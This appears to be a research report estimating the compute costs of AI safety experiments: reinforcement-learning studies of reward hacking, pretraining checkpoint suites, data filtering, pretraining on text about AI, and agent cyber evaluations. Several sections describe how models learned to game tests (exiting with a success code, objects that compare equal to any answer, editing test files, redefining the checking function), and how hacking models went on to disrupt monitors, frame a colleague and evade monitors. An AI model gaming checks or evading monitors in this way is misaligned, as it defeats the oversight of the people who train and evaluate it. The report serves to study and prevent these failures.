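*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark that Aria Wong published in 2025, gives realistic numbers. She trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for 200 steps. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, with at most 1,536 tokens per rollout. That comes to 51,200 rollouts and up to 79 million tokens, or 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 examples of insecure code would take about 1/44 as much compute (author's estimates).

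Wong's run would have taken 2.2 GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the first section, but it took about three hours on four H200s, or about 12 GPU-hours. The last row of the table applies the same slowdown to an 8B model that reasons at length, with 768 rollouts per step averaging 8,000 tokens each.

| Run | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours at full speed | Likely GPU-hours | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
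| Fine-tune 4B on 6,000 examples | 3 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.05 | 0.5 | $2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B, short answers, 200 steps | 79 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 | 12 | $42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8B, long reasoning, 200 steps | 1.2 billion | 9.8 × 10¹⁹ | 68 | 375 | $1,300 |

These figures are the author's estimates, except for the 12 GPU-hours, which were measured. Three seeds of the 8B run, plus three control seeds, would cost about $7,900.

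### Where the chip time goes

Generating text is slow because the model writes one token at a time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 80 chips for a typical run at Meta, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to train on them. The run used no reference copy of the model, so generation accounted for a quarter of the FLOP, but it took four-fifths of the chips. If both groups of chips were equally busy, a FLOP of generation took about 12 times as much chip time as a FLOP of training (author's estimate).

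Chips also sit idle when the update has to wait for the longest rollout, as it does in the simplest arrangement. If most answers end within 3,000 tokens and one runs to 14,000, the hardware does little useful work for most of the generation time. Khatri and colleagues avoided this by having some chips keep generating while the others updated the model, so some rollouts came from a slightly outdated version. Models trained this way reached about the same final performance with much less compute.

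Grading can slow a run too. Code written by a model has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage, and this uses ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Wong recommends at least 32 processor cores to keep four GPUs supplied.

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score, because GRPO compares each attempt with their average. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of cases (author's estimate).

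The same arithmetic affects how long a model takes to discover a hack. Wong's model could pass by redefining the function that tested its answer. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts, or about once every four steps with 256 rollouts per step (author's estimate). That was enough for hacking to take over within 80 to 100 steps in every run she observed. If the starting rate had been a hundred times lower, a 200-step run might have produced no examples to reinforce. When a hack is that rare, researchers can run more rollouts or tell the model about the hack.

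### Anthropic's experiment in production environments

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) tested whether a model that learns to use reward hacks becomes more widely misaligned. The Anthropic team told the model about the hacks in one of two ways. They either trained a pretrained model further on synthetic documents describing the hacks, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text, or described the hacks in the prompt. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the hacks worked. This description of the design comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), which repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute.

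The model could use three hacks: ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or changing a file so that failed tests appeared as passes.

The researchers then gave the models six tests of misalignment, including questions about their goals and chances to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to hack also misbehaved on these tests. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic found that the documents alone did not raise the misalignment score, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused the misalignment. This makes the result more worrying than emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, because developers could cause such misalignment without intending to train bad behaviour.

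Three remedies helped: preventing the hacking, for example by penalising it; making safety training more varied; and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but this affected its other behaviour less, presumably because hacking no longer meant defying anyone's wishes.

Anthropic did not name the model, so the compute used is hard to estimate. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, a run with as many tokens as the 8B example would cost about $16,000 (author's estimate). Some outside groups could afford that, but they could not get Claude's parameters, the production environments or the details of Anthropic's later training stages, so they could not tell whether the result was specific to Claude.

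### Repetitions on open models

To find out, Golechha and colleagues used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Olmo's developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, so the team could add the synthetic documents before any chat training, as Anthropic had. They chose competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and made them vulnerable to the same three hacks, so cheating was a much easier way to earn a reward than solving the problems.

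Preparing the models for reinforcement learning was fairly cheap. The team trained them on about 150 million tokens of synthetic documents and 216 million tokens of instructions. Full training of the 32B model on both would take 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 49 GPU-hours and $170 at full speed. Reinforcement learning on the same model would cost about $5,200 per run if it used as many tokens as the 8B example (author's estimates). The team describes more than 30 such runs across its four models and did most of the training on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol.

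All four models learned to use the hacks when the prompt described them, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to use them. When only the documents described the hacks, the Olmo models learned to use them and the GPT-OSS models did not.

The wider misalignment was patchy. In the table, the general questions are those from the original insecure-code experiment.

| Model and source of the hacks | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Published average |
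|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

A single test, framing a colleague, accounts for most of the higher averages. The averages also appear to count as zeros two tests that the team had dropped. Averaging only the four remaining tests would raise the top score from 12.8% to about 19% (author's estimate). But the 7B control, trained the same way but without working hacks, also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking doesn't explain all of the 7B model's score.

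The results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because Golechha and colleagues used a stricter grader, which counted only clear malice, deception or pursuit of power. They had found that the original graders often marked confused or evasive answers from smaller models as misaligned. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned. As a benchmark that needed little compute, they also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which raised its average misalignment by about 4 percentage points. A method that needed much more compute had produced misalignment in roughly the same range in the same model.

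Unexpectedly, models trained with a higher penalty for drifting from the reference copy often wrote reasoning that appeared to work on the problem honestly, then submitted a hack anyway. They also seemed less misaligned on the tests. The team suspects a link but says it has too few runs to be sure. A researcher who drops the reference copy to save a fifth of the FLOP may therefore also change the result.

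Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak effect. They could not easily train models above 500 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalise more. Their other suggestions concern data and methods. Open models may not associate cheating with being bad as strongly as Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of their own character. A model with only three hacks to learn can also memorise them without developing a general tendency to cheat. One reader tested this last idea by deleting the reasoning of a released checkpoint, and the model still hacked in all 20 samples.

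But more variety may not bring the misalignment back. Another group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a much wider range of hacks, without planted documents. Both models learned to hack frequently, but the group saw almost no other misalignment.

Even getting a model to hack can take many runs. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Wong's Qwen model learned quickly, but it had only one loophole to exploit, and the prompt named the function it had to overwrite.

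### Testing remedies on a small model

Wong's benchmark tests whether a developer can stop a model from learning to hack without making it worse at coding, a narrower question that suits a small compute budget. After training with the loophole, the model hacked 79% of the time on test problems, while a version trained without it almost never did.

Wong tested monitors that flagged hacked rollouts, which the software then either penalised or screened out of the update. With a perfect monitor, penalties cut hacking to about zero and screening cut it to 0.9%, and both models solved more problems than the one trained without a loophole. Penalties based on a linear probe prevented hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. Penalties based on a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy failed in one run of three. Inoculation prompting gave partial protection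 that varied widely between runs. Wong did not test whether it stops hacking from spreading into wider misalignment, which is what Anthropic had mainly used it for.

Most runs either avoided hacking entirely or ended with the model hacking about half the time, so single runs are misleading. If a remedy fails in a third of runs, three seeds will all succeed 30% of the time. A researcher needs eight seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and those eight runs would cost about $340 for this model (author's estimates).

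Wong's funding request, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, lists a total project cost of $7,909, including $7,025 for GPU rental. The roughly 50 runs in the published comparisons would cost around $2,200, so the project used about three times the compute of its reported runs (author's estimates). The other $884 paid for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to act as a monitor. If all of that went on the six reported runs with this monitor, it cost $147 per run, more than three times the GPU cost per run. It was also the least effective realistic monitor, with accuracy of around 50% during training.

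In follow-up work, Wong, Engels and others added two environments, in which the model could earn rewards by flattering medical patients or inventing biographical facts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports in its conference abstract that better monitors cut hacking there from 70–100% to 0%. In another version of the paper, Wong and Engels (2026) claim only that some of the remedies brought hacking down to its level before training. They also found that models could learn to evade highly accurate monitors. Monitors that gave the model more information suppressed hacking better but were easier to evade. Adding easier problems also reduced hacking, perhaps because the model could then earn rewards honestly.

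A 4B model suits these experiments because they need many repeats and a clear measure of success. The experiments cannot show whether a larger model would find subtler ways to evade the same monitor.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Khatri and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether small reinforcement learning runs predict large ones. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which would cost $1.4 million even at the H100 price used here. They tested individual design choices on an 8B model with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, repeated the main comparisons at 16,000 GPU-hours, and finished with one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $349,000 at the same price (author's estimates).

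They measured how often the model solved held-out mathematics problems and fitted this curve:

gain so far = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run reaches 90% of its eventual gain at three times C_mid. The formula has separate parameters for a method's ceiling and its speed, so a method that is ahead early in training can still end with lower performance.

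In practice, smaller batches and shorter reasoning did better at first, then fell behind. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers were hitting the length limit. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A negative result from one short run may therefore be due to the training recipe rather than the idea being tested.

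With a stable recipe, the predictions were good. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, close to the actual result. But most of these forecasts extended only to twice the compute used for the fit, and the longest to roughly three times. The fits also excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when performance rose rapidly and almost linearly before it began to follow the curve. Wong's whole project used about 2,000 GPU-hours (author's estimate), so a typical safety experiment may end before such forecasts become possible.

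Khatri and colleagues forecast the success rate on problems similar to the training problems, which rises smoothly. Alignment researchers also want to predict reward hacking, which can take over within a few steps once the model finds an exploit, and two seeds of the same run can end differently. The reward curve may look normal throughout, because successful hacks are scored as successes. Nobody has shown that a small run can predict when a larger model will start hacking, or whether the hacking will spread to other behaviour. Such predictions matter more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that other companies have since increased their reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between models.

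### Renting chips or a training service

Wong's project shows that outsiders can already do this kind of research on rented hardware. Before she had access to the compute budget of MATS, the research training programme she was joining, she rented H200s from Vast.ai and Runpod. Each run that used a probe cost about $60, at $3.43 per GPU-hour. Her adviser, Neel Nanda, said the bill was high because reinforcement learning needs so much compute. She released the environment, and another researcher reports that it replicates and speeds up their own experiments.

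A researcher who rents chips still has to coordinate generation, grading and training. Hosted training services take over much of this work. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines, the researcher writes the training loop and supplies the tasks and rewards, while the company runs an open-weight model on its own chips and charges by the token. At an assumed price of $0.40 per million tokens for generation and the same for training, the 8B example would cost about $980 instead of $1,300 (author's estimate). More importantly, the researcher does not have to pay for idle chips or reserve enough chips to hold a large model, so a small group can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for a few steps and stop.

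These services are less useful for some safety research. A probe has to read the model's activations during training, so a service that returns only text and token probabilities cannot support it. Users also have to build their own tasks and pay for the sandboxes used for grading. A hosted service could help Golechha and colleagues test models larger than 120 billion parameters, but it would not give them Anthropic's production environments.

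## Training from scratch: checkpoint suites and altered pretraining data

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained model, so experiments that use only these methods cannot show when a trait appeared during pretraining, whether another seed would have produced it, or whether the model would have it if pretrained on different text. To answer these questions, researchers must pretrain models themselves or use pretraining runs that others have released.

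### Pythia and its checkpoints

To find out when a trait appears, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training and a record of the text the model had processed by each one. Before *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), no public set of language models offered both across a wide range of sizes. *Pythia* provides models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. It also includes a second copy of each size, trained on a version of the dataset without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models. Each model has 154 checkpoints, 11 from the first 512 steps of training and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

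Training all eight model sizes one time took 136,070 A100-hours, 78% of it for the two largest models. The whole project used 544,280 A100-hours, four times as much, because the team trained on two versions of the dataset and then retrained everything to remove small inconsistencies in the settings. By the 6ND rule, one set of eight models takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. At the H100 speed and price assumed in the first section, one set would cost about $108,000 and the whole project about $430,000 (author's estimates).

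The shared data order let the team test whether models are more likely to memorise text that comes late in training. They prompted models with the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. Memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer cannot prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end.

Another finding required many model sizes and many checkpoints. From about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose subjects came up more often in the training text. This pattern was largely absent in smaller models, so a study limited to 1B models would have missed it. Researchers also needed checkpoints from during training to tell when the pattern began.

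### Ten seeds instead of one

Pythia has one run for each size and dataset, so its users cannot tell whether a pattern is general or specific to the random seed, which sets the order of the training text as well as the initial weights. Biderman and colleagues considered training 25 seeds but estimated that this would cost about $10 million. The cost rises in proportion to the number of seeds, while the uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of that number, so ten seeds cost ten times as much as one but make the average only about three times as precise.

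| Model | A100-hours per run | FLOP per run | One seed | Ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | $300 | $3,000 |
| 410M | 2,540 | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| 1.4B | 7,120 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | $6,100 | $61,000 |
| 6.9B | 33,500 | 1.2 × 10²² | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 12B | 72,300 | 2.2 × 10²² | $52,000 | $520,000 |
| All eight sizes | 136,070 | 4.5 × 10²² | $108,000 | $1.1 million |

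The A100-hours are Biderman and colleagues' figures. The rest are the author's estimates, with prices for H100s.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) kept the cost of repeated training runs down by using small models. It added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These 45 runs produced about 7,000 new checkpoints and, with the original runs, gave ten seeds per size. The paper does not report GPU-hours, but Pythia's figures imply about 40,000 on A100s, only a fifth more than a single run of the 6.9B model. The same work would cost about $27,000 on H100s (author's estimates).

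Most runs followed the same course. At every size, test scores began to improve around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Average accuracy differed little between seeds, but individual answers differed much more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with the same average score may therefore behave differently in a particular situation, which is a problem for alignment researchers who test only a few scenarios.

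In two of the ten 410M runs, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the final scores were clearly worse. If those ten runs are typical, a researcher who trains one 410M model has a 20% chance of a bad run, and one who compares two datasets with a single run each has a 36% chance of at least one bad run (author's estimates).

Statistics calculated from the parameters showed the bad runs diverging long before their scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed data from about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. Stopping bad runs at that point would save only 16% of their compute.

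### What a release saves

Once a team has released its checkpoints, other researchers pay only for analysis. Running a million tokens of test questions through all 154 checkpoints of a 6.9B model takes about 1.5 GPU-hours and costs $5, or $50 if it runs at a tenth of the usual speed, while training the model would cost $30,000. Even measuring the local learning coefficient at every checkpoint would cost about $1,500. Storage may be a bigger obstacle, since the checkpoints fill about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter (author's estimates).

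If a project doesn't release its checkpoints, the next researcher who needs them has to pay for training again. Van der Wal and colleagues cite a 2024 project in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. The intermediate checkpoints are not public, and repeating the runs would cost about $210,000 (author's estimate).

Researchers now use newer models for some of the work they once did with Pythia. Golechha and colleagues, for example, used Olmo 3's public checkpoints in their reward hacking experiments. To study the effects of training data, researchers can use two sets of 6.9B models, one from *Deep Ignorance* and one from a 2026 project on text about AI. Within each set, the models share an architecture and differ mainly in their training text. Neither set repeats training runs with different seeds, so PolyPythias is still useful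 for studying variation between seeds, although its models are small.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model that never learned about biological threats is harder to misuse than one that learned about them but was trained to withhold the information. This matters most for open-weight models, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The test requires training a model from scratch, since a model fine-tuned from an existing one would already have the knowledge.

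The researchers, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter discarded only the flagged documents that a small language model selected. The team then trained 6.9B-parameter models with Pythia's architecture on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more specialised, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining or annealing.

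At $3.49 an hour, the 15,632 GPU-hours reported for each run cost about $55,000. The 6ND rule gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, but the team counted 3.14 × 10²². The team's count is higher mainly because the chips repeated part of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, which helped raise the multiplier from 6 to 8.32.

Filtering used less than 1% as many FLOP as training, but it occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half. Those 2,880 GPU-hours are 18% of the chip time of a training run and would cost about $10,000 (author's estimates). A FLOP count therefore greatly understates the cost of this step, although several runs can use the same filtered text.

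The team did all the pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. The released models required four main-stage runs and eight midtraining runs, because the team branched several midtraining runs from the same checkpoint. Together these would take about 68,000 GPU-hours and cost $238,000, half the value of the contract (author's estimates). Pilots, unreleased runs, idle time or a higher hourly price could account for the rest.

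Filtering cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of threat-related biology from 43% to 34–37% (chance is 25%). When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to roughly chance. General knowledge scores barely changed. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool would need other protection.

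### Changing what a model reads about AI

The other set of 6.9B models was trained to study behaviour rather than knowledge. Pretraining text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from them that an AI is expected to act this way, and then do so when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by changing the text about AI and leaving nearly everything else the same.

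One study compared four models. One was trained on unaltered text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety, not those drawn from textbooks. Results on the textbook scenarios therefore show whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

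| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. *Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation, based on other studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less safe. It hypothesises that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but is less suited to general tendencies, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

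The difference persisted after all four models were trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. However, the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

Tice and colleagues put each full run at about 20,000 H100-hours, or $70,000, so the three models with altered text would cost about $209,000 to train. The 6ND rule gives a lower figure of about 16,000 hours and $56,000 per run. For the fourth model, the team reused the unfiltered checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* and repeated only midtraining, which saved about $63,000. They also generated 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, which would cost about $4,400 at an assumed price of $0.40 per million tokens (author's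 estimates).

### Cheaper substitutes

A full run may be unnecessary if altering only the text used late in training is enough. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues started from Pythia checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced measured gender bias in models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. For the largest model, this took 21 billion tokens instead of 300 billion and cost about $2,100 instead of $30,000 (author's estimate).

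Tice and colleagues compared changes made late in training with full runs. In one version, they added synthetic documents only during midtraining. In another, they trained a finished base model on a billion more tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining.

| Design | Tokens to train on | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 6.9B | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,800 | $55,000 |
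| Full run, 690M | 55 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 158 | $550 |
| Repeat midtraining, 6.9B | 50 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,440 | $5,000 |
| Continue from a finished model, 6.9B | 1 billion | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | $100 |

These are the author's estimates from the 6ND rule. They exclude the synthetic text and later training.

The cheapest design did almost as well as the most expensive one. After instruction training, the model given good examples throughout pretraining made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only in the last billion tokens. A researcher who wants a better-behaved 6.9B model therefore has little reason to spend $55,000, and can instead use that money to try hundreds of document collections.

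However, training on altered data only late can be misleading about how a trait develops. After instruction training, the model that saw stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the unaltered model, but when the stories came late, the increase in misalignment persisted. The late experiment alone would have suggested that such stories do lasting harm, while the full run suggests that instruction training can more than reverse it. Continuing from a finished model also can't show the effect of leaving text out of pretraining, because the model has already learned from that text.

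Smaller models take less compute to train, but they may score too low on a benchmark to show an intervention's effect. All the models van der Wal and colleagues trained did no better than chance on several of the harder benchmarks. *Deep Ignorance* stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had reached 50% accuracy on the full biology benchmark. A smaller or more briefly trained model might have scored so low without filtering that filtering made no visible difference. Tice and colleagues also had to include a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize their models with the format.

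Using a single seed saves the most money in a full-scale study. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* show variation across eight versions of each prompt, not across training runs, because Tice and colleagues could not afford more seeds. Three seeds for each of the four models would take about 240,000 GPU-hours and cost $840,000 (author's estimate). They cite PolyPythias as evidence that training is stable across seeds, but it only covers models up to 410M parameters, and two of the ten runs at that size went wrong.

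Large effects are fairly safe from this problem. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, especially since the models given the same kind of documents late in training also improved. But it could easily explain the two-point difference between early and late training. It could also explain some of the two to four points that the better-behaved models lost on general benchmarks.

### Whether the results hold at larger sizes

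A frontier-scale run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 22,000 times as much compute as one of these 6.9B runs, so the results may not carry over. The evidence on scale is mixed. In PolyPythias, which covers models from 14M to 410M parameters, measures of how well models represented grammar and meaning followed nearly the same course at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. That supports using small models to study basic language learning within that range. But the link Biderman and colleagues found between accuracy and word frequency appeared only in larger models.

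Changing the data may matter more in larger models. The pronoun experiment had its strongest effects on the larger Pythia models, and on one test it reversed the 6.9B model's bias. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that tendencies learned in pretraining become harder to change as models and datasets grow.

Nobody knows whether a larger model would need more synthetic text. If synthetic text had to make up 1% of the training tokens, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion synthetic tokens, costing about $60,000 at the price assumed above (author's estimate). If a fixed amount is enough, the cost would be negligible.

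A more serious limitation is that frontier models go through much more training after pretraining. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which could weaken or remove the effect. Their test also asked models to choose between two written actions, because models of this size cannot reliably carry out long tasks with tools. The team trained several weak models instead of one or two stronger ones so that they could compare more kinds of text. These results do not show whether a capable agent would behave better when it had a real opportunity to deceive someone.

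Repeating the full design with more capable models would far exceed most research budgets. Training four 70B models the way Apertus was trained would take about 24 million GPU-hours and cost $84 million. A frontier developer could test the late-training version much more cheaply. Training a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token on another billion tokens would take about 1,250 GPU-hours and cost $4,400 (author's estimates), plus the cost of repeating the later training. Outside researchers could try the same on a large open-weight model if its developer had released a checkpoint from before instruction training.

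## Evaluations: the inference cost of testing AI agents

The pretraining studies tested their models mainly with multiple-choice questions, which take very little compute compared with training. Testing an AI agent takes far more, because the agent works through a long task with tools such as a command line or a web browser. A thorough test of one model can cost thousands of dollars, even though it involves no training.

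The cost of either kind of test is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

An exam of 200 science questions might use 300 tokens for each question and 1,000 for each answer. Running it costs about $3 at the prices assumed earlier for debates, $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Small models cost less. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running several benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Among models that had at some point offered the best score for their price, the median run cost $0.08.

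Agents use more tokens because the model rereads its transcript at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. After 100 steps, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about five million tokens in total. After 200 steps, it has read about 20 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read, at least until the software replaces old parts of the transcript with a summary.

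Providers charge roughly a tenth of the usual price for text the model has already processed, according to Gundlach and colleagues. With this discount, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. These figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published in July 2026.

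| Test of one model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, short answers | 200 | 1 | 1,300 | $12 | $3 |
| Questions, long reasoning | 200 | 1 | 10,300 | $15 | $30 |
| Agent, 10-million-token limit | 100 | 5 | 10 million | $0.85 | $4,250 |
| Agent, 50-million-token limit | 100 | 5 | 50 million | $0.85 | $21,250 |

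These are the author's estimates. The agent rows assume that every attempt reaches its limit, but many stop earlier. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some tasks also need their own chips. On PostTrainBench, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, each agent gets ten hours on an H100, which adds $35 per attempt at the price used here.

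### How many attempts are enough

An agent may solve a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat each task. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the uncertainty in the average score is:

standard error = √((B + W / k) / n)

B measures how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much luck affects a single attempt. The true average usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

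If a model has an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest, B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. The table assumes $8.50 per attempt, the price of ten million tokens.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $850 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | $4,250 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | $17,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | $4,250 | 2.2 points |

With 100 tasks, repeats cannot bring the error below 3.0 points, because the tasks may be unusually easy or hard. New tasks reduce the error faster for the same compute, but someone has to write them. Repeats help more if evaluators only want to know how the model does on these 100 tasks. B then no longer contributes to the error, and five attempts per task cut it from 4.0 points to 1.8 (author's estimates).

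The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), found that allowing for this could more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if an agent succeeds in three attempts out of three, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

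### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's longest tests have very few tasks, and each attempt is very long. One of these tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

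Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $850, or $85 each. Ten would cost roughly $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Mythos Preview was more expensive, but a circulated figure of $12,500 per attempt is too high. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a personal blog post, explains that this figure prices all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, although text it reads costs $25 per million before any discount. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6 and used a similar mix of tokens, an attempt would cost about $425 and ten would cost about $4,250 (author's estimate).

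AISI used fewer tokens to test some older models by stopping most runs early. It averaged results over 15 runs up to ten million tokens, but over only five from there to 100 million. Compared with 15 full runs, this saves up to 60% of the tokens (author's estimate), but the results above ten million tokens are less certain.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty anyway, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded six times in ten. Two versions with identical ability would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time (author's estimates). But there was other evidence of improvement. The later version completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had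 never completed it.

Neither network had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended networks, however many attempts AISI pays for.

### When the token limit decides the score

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens might have concluded that none of the models could complete the task.

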